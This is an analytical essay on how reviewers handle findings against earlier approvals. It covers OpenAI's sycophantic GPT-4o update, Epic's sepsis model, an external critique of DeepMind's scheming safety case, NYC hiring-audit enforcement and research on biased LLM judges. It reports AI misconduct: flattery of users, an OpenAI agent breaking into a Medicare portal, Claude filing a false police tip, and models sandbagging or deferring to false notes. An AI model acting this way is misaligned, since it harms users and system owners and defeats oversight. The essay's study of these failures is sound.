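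The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but in that case the people who approved the release could easily have had a more precise warning than "slightly off".

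The April 2025 episode doesn't show whether the wish for more users affected how OpenAI weighed the evidence. The company certainly had that motive, and its decision was consistent with it, but a manager with no interest in growth might also have trusted figures from many users over a colleague's hunch. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case where users loved an update that failed a *numerical* test for flattery. A company that simply trusted numbers would hold that update back, while one that mainly wanted growth would look for a reason to release it. OpenAI had no such test at the time.

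OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

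OpenAI reversed its own approval of the update unusually quickly, but this doesn't show that it had become a fairer judge in that time. Anyone with an account could reproduce the fault in a minute, so the update was hard to defend credibly. Going back was also easy because the old version still existed. Once users were angry, OpenAI had a commercial reason to withdraw the update too.

On 29 April, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback when training the update. On 2 May, it added that it had overridden its own testers. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This commitment is useful because OpenAI made it before the next disputed update.

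### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which again became the default for hundreds of millions of people. The company described it as having "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI did not restore an older version because that would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

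HH lost its approval within days because of a finding that also counted against GG, though less strongly. GG kept its approval. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, a default model that flattered users less.

An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. That was a sensible first step, but OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of psychological distress.

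Keeping GG could still have been reasonable. A reviewer might accept some flattery in return for better answers about science, and every older version also had faults. But that judgment depends on how much harm the flattery did, which OpenAI could not estimate well because it had test scores for the improvements it would lose but very little information about users in crisis.

The Times reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases aren't all attributable to GG, and without a comparison group nobody can say how many would have happened anyway, but they do show that there was a possible harm to look for.

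Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that the pressure for growth had returned by October 2025. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Staff who objected to the next popular update would therefore face much the same pressure as in April, though this doesn't mean that OpenAI broke its promise about blocking launches.

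### Epic's sepsis model

An older dispute, from 2021, concerned a product that many buyers had approved based on the seller's figures. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, offered a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it.

The usual measure of such a model is the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic's own documents report an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model.

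In June 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test of a sepsis prediction model in JAMA Internal Medicine. Across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model's AUC was only 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays. About one in eight of these (843) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

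Epic objected that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. The objection has some merit, because patients differ between hospitals and the study covered only one health system. A hospital can also choose its own threshold, catching more cases if it accepts more false alarms.

Changing the threshold could not have raised the model's AUC from 0.63 to the figures in Epic's documents, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on Michigan's own patients might have raised it that far. Epic's objection also cast doubt on the earlier approvals, because any hospital that had switched the model on without tuning it was using it in the way Epic now criticised.

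In October 2022, about 15 months after the study, Casey Ross reported in the health news outlet STAT that Epic was overhauling the model. Epic now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders can score well in a test while giving doctors little new information.

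Epic had a financial reason to dispute the study. But its advice on local training fits what it said in 2021 about tuning, so the company may have believed its first reply and also learned from the criticism. The change in how the model used antibiotic orders is better evidence that the original product needed more than tuning. This evidence does not show what Epic's staff privately thought when they first read the study.

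### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Epic and its critics at least had a common number to argue about. A safety case for a frontier model usually depends on a longer chain of reasoning, and a reviewer can attack it at any point. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 about *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument, which it applied to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, goes roughly as follows:

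1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both *stealth* at the level of the most skilled humans, meaning the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and *situational awareness*, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.
3. So it can't cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

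The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but in April 2026 Barrett and colleagues argued in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that neither premise had enough support. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified what the main claim meant before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

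They objected to the first premise on the grounds that people can do enormous damage without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. They attributed the damage in both cases to access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary controls.

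Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues set as a financial threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas the safety case was mainly about deliberate, covert action. Still, if ordinary checks let a disastrous mistake through, they might also miss sabotage that looks like a mistake. The safety case included the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short analogy with human employees to support it.

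On the second premise, they thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on these particular tasks, but only weak support to Google DeepMind's conclusion that it lacked such stealth in real use. Their verdict on situational awareness was similar. One reason was that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

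They also complained that the safety case was vague about what it covered. It did not define "severe harm", and the model's stated use, "internal deployment", could mean use by Google DeepMind alone or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Google DeepMind had also listed some possible flaws in its own argument without explaining why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

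Barrett and colleagues deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of people who write safety cases. Their result is therefore best read as the strongest case for one side. They did praise the safety case for setting out its argument unusually clearly, and said that its gaps reflected the state of the field rather than a failing specific to Google DeepMind.

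Their experience also shows a practical limit of likelihood ratios. They used the ratios to weigh each piece of evidence but did not publish numerical estimates in their main findings, because the estimates were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the work found the exercise valuable but its output not directly useful. An outsider who asks a reviewer for a likelihood ratio may therefore learn more from the explanation than from the number.

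The finding by Barrett and colleagues reversed an approval only if Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not tell whether it had, or whether the case was only a piece of research. The company cited the case in its published description of the model, which suggests that the case played a role in the release, but its safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory.

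The timing also lowered the stakes. Google DeepMind had published the case in May 2025 and expected it to hold for immediate successors within four months, but the review appeared 11 months after publication. By then, even a company that accepted every criticism would have had little reason to withdraw anything, though good reason to write the next safety case differently.

Barrett and colleagues don't report in the main paper what Google DeepMind thought of their draft. Such silence is weak evidence of motivated reasoning. A company may ignore a good criticism because it is unwelcome, because the model is out of date or because nobody has the job of replying. A review that took four person-months can end with no record of whether its criticisms were right. When a developer publishes a safety case, it could prevent this by naming the person who must answer objections.

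### New York City's checks on hiring tools

The clearest comparison between an original reviewer and a fresh one comes from New York, where two public bodies looked at the same companies. Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Mayuga (2025), then the city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection, told a city council hearing that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer pays an independent auditor to calculate how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and must then publish a summary.

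New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on that work. The state auditors looked at the same 32 companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

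The 17 violations were only potential, so some may not be confirmed, and one company may account for several. But even if only a third were real, the city would still have missed most of them. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers published the results.

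The state auditors attributed the gap to the department's methods. The department had a formal workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it used neither when deciding whether a company might be breaking the law. That points towards carelessness or a shortage of staff rather than a wish to protect employers. The department had no earlier approval to defend when it first looked at the 32 companies, so that motive can't explain the original misses.

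In its reply to the state auditors, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits. It promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and review bias audits more rigorously. But it declined to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might look at some of them. It also declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violations without them.

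The department thus accepted criticism of its methods but would not commit to reopening the judgments those methods had produced. It is easier to admit that a procedure could be better than to admit that particular companies passed when they shouldn't have. Either a defensive reviewer or an overstretched one would respond this way. The department cited limited resources, and new procedures may prevent more harm than a second look at old files. In this case, however, a second look would have taken little work, since the state auditors had already identified what to check.

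The department also said that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is the weakest part of its reply, because the two obvious sources of such evidence, its own reviews and public complaints, were both faulty. Its reviews had found one problem where others found 17. When the state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. If real callers fared the same, the department received only about one in four attempted complaints, and other people may have given up because the instructions were unclear. Once the department knew this, it could no longer treat the lack of complaints as good evidence that violations were rare.

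The 32 companies were also a favourable sample, because each had published an audit, and employers that ignored the law altogether would not have been included. Compliance also does not mean that a tool is fair. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who studied 44 published reports on such audits, note that critics, including some of the auditors, say the audits do not fully evaluate a hiring tool.

By November 2026 the department had a new head, Sam Levine, with a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect much tougher enforcement and to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine had no part in the reviews that the state auditors criticised, so he can easily disown them. But Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded the department for many purposes, including action on hidden fees and subscriptions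 that are hard to cancel, so the audit and the new reviewer do not explain the whole change.

### Two incidents in 2026

In the cases so far, someone else brought the finding to the responsible organisation. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered for themselves that one of their models had done something it shouldn't have on someone else's website. Neither company had issued a public approval ruling this out, but each had given a model access to the live internet, which implies that it had judged its safeguards good enough.

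The OpenAI incident is the better documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

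OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.

| Interval | Length | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days at most | OpenAI |
| From the internal record to the email | 29 days at least | OpenAI |
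| From the email to its first reading | About a day and a half | Services Australia |
| From the email to confirmation of the weakness | 5 days | Services Australia |
| From the email to word reaching the prime minister's office | 9 days | Australian officials |

The first interval is the longest, but it is the least useful for understanding how people judge evidence. As far as the documents show, nobody at OpenAI had yet noticed the breach, so nobody could have explained it away. OpenAI found the incident by searching its own past runs, and it might otherwise have stayed hidden. The search is some evidence that the company was not avoiding bad news, which would have been a form of selective exposure.

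The following 29 days are harder to excuse. By then OpenAI knew that its agent had broken into a government system, but the system's owner did not. OpenAI may have spent the time checking the facts, taking legal advice or dealing with other incidents from the same search, or it may have been in no hurry to report an embarrassment. The published dates do not show which. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company took too long, and that complaint is fair whatever the reason for the delay.

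Services Australia had no earlier approval of OpenAI's agent to defend and an obvious interest in protecting its own portal, yet it still took a day and a half to open the email and five days to confirm the problem. Ordinary bureaucracy can therefore explain a delay of some days, but it less easily explains one of four weeks.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. A month later the company disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical", but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). A new reporting process should help staff tell the right colleague sooner once they notice an incident, but it can't help with incidents that nobody notices.

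Anthropic's incident did much less damage. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". OpenAI's delay was not much longer, at 83 days from the breach to the email. But Anthropic's two months include the time before it detected the tip, so they don't show whether it hesitated to report the bad news once it knew.

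On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described this and other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It called the impact minimal but still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, in effect withdrawing a permission it had previously thought safe.

To test whether either company is slow because the news is bad, one could compare each delay with how quickly the same company passes on good news. For example, if OpenAI's security team finds a serious flaw in another organisation's software that does not involve misconduct by an OpenAI model, it has a reason to report the flaw and little to be embarrassed about. If such reports usually went out within a week of confirmation, while reports of its own agents' break-ins took a month, the gap would be much better evidence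 of a motive than the 29 days alone, though differences in legal risk might explain part of it.

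## Do AI models that act as reviewers stick to earlier verdicts?

In experiments, AI models tend to judge their own earlier work leniently when they can still see it, but they also abandon correct verdicts too readily when someone contradicts them. It is therefore unclear whether a model would judge a finding against an approved system more fairly than the people who approved it, even though it has no client to lose and no career to protect. These experiments tested AI reviewers directly, but the models mostly judged single pieces of code, short texts or finished tasks, which are much smaller than a system awaiting release.

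### How an earlier verdict reaches an LLM judge

Software sends an LLM judge a prompt containing the work under review and the criteria, and the judge returns a score or a pass/fail verdict, often with reasons. Some judges can also run checks, such as opening files, querying a database or executing code.

Halloran remembers approving the prescription checker in March, but a model normally starts each conversation with only its training and the text in its *context*, which is everything the software has given it to read. An earlier verdict usually has to be in that text to have any effect. Sometimes the model wrote it earlier in the same conversation, as when a coding agent makes a change and then reviews it. Sometimes the software passes on a note, label or score from an earlier reviewer, who may be a person or another model. If Halloran asked an LLM judge to assess the pharmacist's log,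 the March approval could affect the assessment only if Halloran left it in the file.

### Judging its own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the same action in two settings. In one, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other, the action appeared in the conversation as something the model itself had just done. The action was identical, so a difference in the ratings couldn't come from its quality or style. The main experiments used four datasets:

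- attempted fixes for real software bugs, which tests could mark as right or wrong
- code with security flaws, which models had written after following malicious instructions hidden in the files
- 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings
- simulated office emails, in which an AI assistant could leak confidential documents

All ten models rated their own actions more favourably in at least some settings. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code. When GPT-5 rated its own bug fixes in a new conversation, a working fix got a higher rating than a faulty one 99% of the time (an AUC of 0.99). When it wrote and rated a fix in the same reply, this fell to 89%, because the ratings of faulty fixes rose most. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0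 when the leak appeared as its own action.

The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own turns of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code did not cause the bias. Average ratings differed by no more than about half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, the AUC was 0.99 in every format, so a developer who tests a judge on a fixed set of other models' code could miss the bias.

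In principle, a developer can avoid the bias simply by moving the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably help. Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges, so the size of the bias in an agent that has worked for hours is unknown. They also gave the models no new evidence against an earlier rating, so their results show how a model might miss a fault in the first place but are weaker evidence of whether it would resist a later finding.

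### Sticking to an answer, or dropping it too fast

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to contradiction. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and answered again. In some trials it could see its first answer, and in others the researchers hid it.

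Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the figures were 39% and 85%. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence, though it provided no new information. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because when the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one in an easier task, the model changed it about three-quarters of the time. The effect of seeing the first answer vanished when the researchers told the model that the answer came from a different model.

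Gemma also made the opposite mistake of changing its answer too readily when its first answer was hidden. Under Bayes' rule, someone answering a question with two options should keep their answer whenever their confidence in it is higher than the accuracy of the adviser who disagrees. Gemma needed to be much more confident than that to keep its answer.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence above which Bayes' rule favours keeping the answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept it |
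|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually changed its answer when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, unless it was at least 77% confident, even though such advice is no better than a coin toss. On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supportive advice moved it only slightly too far.

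The two faults partly cancelled out when the first answer was visible. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in that answer was on average 0.30 too low when it was hidden, but only 0.09 too high when it was visible. Hiding an earlier verdict from a model can therefore make its final judgment worse if the model overreacts to criticism. The faults happened to balance this way in one model on one kind of question, so a developer would have to measure both before choosing what to hide.

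A model that audits another can also yield to argument. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a test with 150 borderline cases, including decisions about whether to certify a model for deployment. The AI auditor gave a private verdict, the audited model explained itself in most cases, and the auditor then gave a final verdict. In 12% of cases, the auditor dropped a valid objection although the explanation contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence cut this to 4%. The auditor made no such mistake in 25 cases without an explanation. With a true rate of 12%, however, 25 cases would still produce no mistakes about 4% of the time (0.88²⁵ ≈ 0.04), so the comparison is only suggestive.

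### A note from an earlier reviewer

Gemma had no special attachment to an answer it thought another model had given. But someone else's verdict can still mislead a judge, even one that can check the facts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges completed work and tools for inspecting it. Their five datasets covered web research, file management, databases, command-line tasks and software repair, and each had a reliable way to tell whether the work had succeeded.

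Each judge assessed every item three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a short note saying that an earlier reviewer had reached the opposite verdict, so the note was false whenever the judge had been right. Brown and colleagues reported that one false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. The table gives the results for all five datasets together.

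| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 67% |

The most accurate judge became the least accurate, so a company can't assume that the judge with the best test scores will be the hardest to mislead.

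Brown and colleagues used a panel of models to sort the failures into three types. In *over-trust*, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, then overrode it to agree with the note. In *hallucination*, it invented evidence or a requirement that justified the change. In *under-investigation*, it stopped looking as soon as it found something that fitted the note. Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus 4.7's failures and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a new database, as the task required, but failed the work because the earlier reviewer had.

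Deferring to another reviewer isn't always a mistake. These judges were right only about three-quarters of the time on their own, and they couldn't know that the researchers had invented the note. If a real reviewer was right 90% of the time and made independent errors, that reviewer would be three times as likely as the judge to be right whenever the two disagreed. But this calculation uses the judge's average accuracy. A judge that has just counted 200 records out of 200 has much better evidence than usual, so it should give the note less weight.

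On four of the five datasets, false notes led judges to condemn good work more often than to pass bad work (61% versus 34% on the database tasks, for example). An LLM judge that re-reviews an approval might therefore be more likely to accept a false finding against it than to defer to a bad approval. Software repair was the exception, with rates of 21% for good work and 36% for bad. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) similarly found that models auditing code for security flaws deferred more to false assurances than to false alarms.

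Earlier verdicts can also sway AI judges that only read and score text. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts, with and without a low score that supposedly came from an earlier review. Seven of the eight gave lower scores on average when they saw the earlier score. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points. Because every earlier score was a fail, this part of the study can't show whether an earlier pass would make models more likely to approve bad work. In a separate test on labelled industry data, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgments into errors.

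*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao et al., 2026) cites a study by Temkit of 12 models, in which favourable or unfavourable earlier turns in a conversation shifted later judgments of the same item. The shift was greatest for items that the model was unsure about.

### What the remedies achieve

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. They counted both the correct verdicts that a contradicting note overturned and the wrong verdicts that it corrected.

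| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second check on whether a fail is justified | 16% | 29% |

No remedy removed the problem, and the two that prevented most harm also lost most of the benefit. The plain instruction may still be worth using. If a judge gets 75 of 100 verdicts right and a note contradicts all 100, the instruction would save about ten correct verdicts and lose four or five corrections. It would be less useful if earlier reviewers are usually right when they disagree with the judge. The researchers also wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might do less against an unexpected one. Kapetanovic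 and colleagues found that neither a warning to disregard the earlier score nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's effect on scores, although the warning improved accuracy on the industry data.

Warning an AI judge about a faulty record may only change what the judge relies on. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), four judges had to spot out-of-date documents. When given a faulty record, they missed some that they had caught from the texts alone. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for three of the four judges, but also brought back their false alarms. They seemed to switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two case by case.

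Judges can also be made to write down the evidence before they rule, but *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) shows why this may not be enough. Its judges listed the evidence for and against claims on which the evidence conflicted, and they were allowed to answer that it conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose one side in 27 cases, and in 18 of those it had listed opposing evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 had listed opposing evidence in 23 of the 33 cases where it chose one side. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) made judges decide from their written record alone, without seeing the original answers again, and agreement with human preferences fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. A written record is useful to whoever audits the judge later, but the judge still needs the original material.

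A company could also give the re-review to a newer model that has never seen the case. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a judge changes the scores for identical facts, and that the newer judge may be stricter or more lenient. Suppose one model passes the prescription checker in March and its successor fails it in October. The checker may have become worse, the first judge may have missed a fault, or the two judges may differ in strictness. Running the new judge on a fixed set of old cases before it reviews the checker would help distinguish these explanations.

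### Escalation of commitment

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Staw's students had put $13.07 million into a failing division they had chosen themselves. In the same situation, o4-mini put in $4.65 million, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had chosen the division. When it advised an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, it never supported the plan in 500 runs. Staw's experiment is famous, so the model may have learned the expected lesson from its training data.

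In other conditions, two copies of the model discussed the investment. They escalated in 99.2% of runs when they were equals, compared with 46.2% when one had the final say. But the published figures for this part are inconsistent. The average share going to one division is given as 46% in one group, 99% in the other and 49% overall, even though the groups were almost the same size. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that panels of AI reviewers entrench each other's mistakes.

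In the last condition, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades and whose career and savings depended on it. On average, it gave that division 69% of the money. There was no comparison group without the personal stakes, and the model may simply have been playing its role. Still, a developer has little reason to give an AI auditor a persona with past decisions to defend. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) also found that models favoured their own past choices more when the set-up suggested that they were in control.

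### Is "motivated" the right word?

Motivated reasoning requires wanting a conclusion to be true, and it is unclear whether models want anything. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more loosely. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, apply it to a model that receives a hint favouring one answer, switches to that answer and writes a justification that never mentions the hint. They could predict this behaviour from the model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning, about as accurately as another model could after reading all the reasoning. The written reasons may therefore come after the conclusion, as they can in people, though a model can follow a hint without wanting the answer to be true.

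Models do not seem to reason in the politically motivated way that people do by default. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies with ten models that had not been told to play a character, and the models did not reproduce the pattern found in people.

Training can also create a bias without any wish on the model's part. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models to grade mathematical solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. The models could solve at least 94% of the problems themselves, but GPT-5 noticed only 52% of the flawed solutions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, noticed 83%, compared with 75% for a group of 195 people on an easier set. The models often worked out the answer, saw that it matched and excused the faulty steps. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to training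 that rewards correct answers more than careful checking. A judge with this habit could pass a safety case because it agrees with the conclusion, even if the argument is flawed.

The other results can be explained in similar ways. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it, and that training on human feedback may make models too deferential to criticism. Brown and colleagues call the deference in their study "motivated", and training that rewards a model for pleasing its graders could conceivably produce something that works like a wish. But their experiment did not vary what the judge stood to gain.

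Researchers could test this better by showing a judge the same approval and the same finding each time and changing only the consequences. For instance, they could tell the judge in half the runs that the company would replace it if it withdrew the approval. If that changed the verdicts, "motivated" would be a reasonable description. If only the presence of the earlier verdict mattered, the better terms would be confirmation bias when the model sticks to its own answer and deference when it gives way to someone else's. In that case, rules against conflicts of interest would not help.

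## When must an approval be reopened?

So far Halloran has decided alone whether a complaint about the prescription checker deserves a second look. A written rule could limit that discretion. American financial auditors have had such a rule for decades. The rules for AI are newer and mostly untested, and the main experiment on deciding in advance when to stop comes from product marketing.

### The procedure in financial auditing

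An auditor reports whether a company's accounts are fairly presented, and investors rely on that report much as a pharmacy relies on Halloran's approval. *AS 2905*, a standard from the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, applies when an auditor learns after signing a report that it may have been mistaken.

The procedure starts only when information arrives. After the report date, the auditor has no duty to make further inquiries unless new information that may affect the report comes to their attention. The auditor then goes through these steps:

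1. Decide whether the information is serious enough, and from a good enough source, that it would have prompted an investigation during the audit. If so, find out as soon as practicable whether it is reliable and whether the facts already existed at the report date. The auditor discusses this with the client and asks for cooperation.
2. Decide whether the report would have been different if the auditor had known.
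3. Decide whether anyone who would care about the information is still relying on the report, or is likely to. The time since publication matters here.
4. If the answers are yes, advise the client to tell those people, usually by issuing corrected accounts with a new audit report.
5. Check that the client has done so.

If the client refuses, the auditor notifies every member of the board. Unless the auditor's lawyer advises otherwise, the auditor then tells the client, the regulators and everyone known to be relying on the report that it is no longer valid.

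Two rules from financial auditing would be useful in AI review. First, when the accounts will probably need revision but a full investigation would take a long time, the client should immediately tell people to stop relying on them and publish the corrections later. This suspension warns the people an error might hurt before its size is settled. Second, the client can't block the process by refusing to cooperate. An auditor who believes the accounts are probably misleading can still announce that the client hasn't helped check new information and that, if the information is true, nobody should rely on the audit report.

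AS 2905 covers only facts that existed at the date of the report, so in Halloran's case a similar rule would apply only to a fault that was already there in March and was missed. If a June update broke the checker, the rule would not require Halloran to do anything. That limit makes sense for accounts, which describe a period that is over, but it would leave a serious gap for software that changes every few weeks.

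### Where a finding can stop

The auditor who signed the report makes nearly all of these decisions. If Halloran followed the same procedure, the pharmacist's log about warfarin and Diflucan could stop at any of five points.

| Decision | How the log could stop there |
|---|---|
| Is it worth investigating? | Halloran assumes the pharmacist made a typing error |
| Is it reliable, and was the fault there in March? | Halloran accepts the developer's suggestion that an update caused it |
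| Would it have changed the approval? | Halloran calls brand names an edge case |
| Is anyone still relying on the approval? | Halloran assumes most pharmacies have moved to version 2 |
| Has the developer told them? | Halloran accepts a vague line in the release notes |

Each of these could be an honest judgment, but a valid finding has to get through all five. If Halloran wrongly stops a valid finding one time in ten at each point, and the errors are independent, about 41% of valid findings never reach the pharmacies (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

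The first decision, whether a piece of information is worth investigating, is probably the most dangerous because the auditor makes it before anyone else is involved. AS 2905 does not itself require the auditor to record the reasons for not investigating. A finding that is dropped later has usually at least been discussed with the client, so somebody may remember it.

### When the evidence was never there

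Sometimes a later review finds nothing wrong with the accounts but discovers that the auditor skipped some of the work. A separate standard covers these cases, and it will soon become much stricter.

The outgoing version of the PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which dates from 1983, applies when an auditor concludes that they left out a necessary procedure. The auditor then considers how much the omission matters, since other tests or later audits may make up for it. The auditor has to do the missing work only if the omission impairs their ability to support the opinion and they believe people are relying on the report. An auditor who can't do the work should consult a lawyer.

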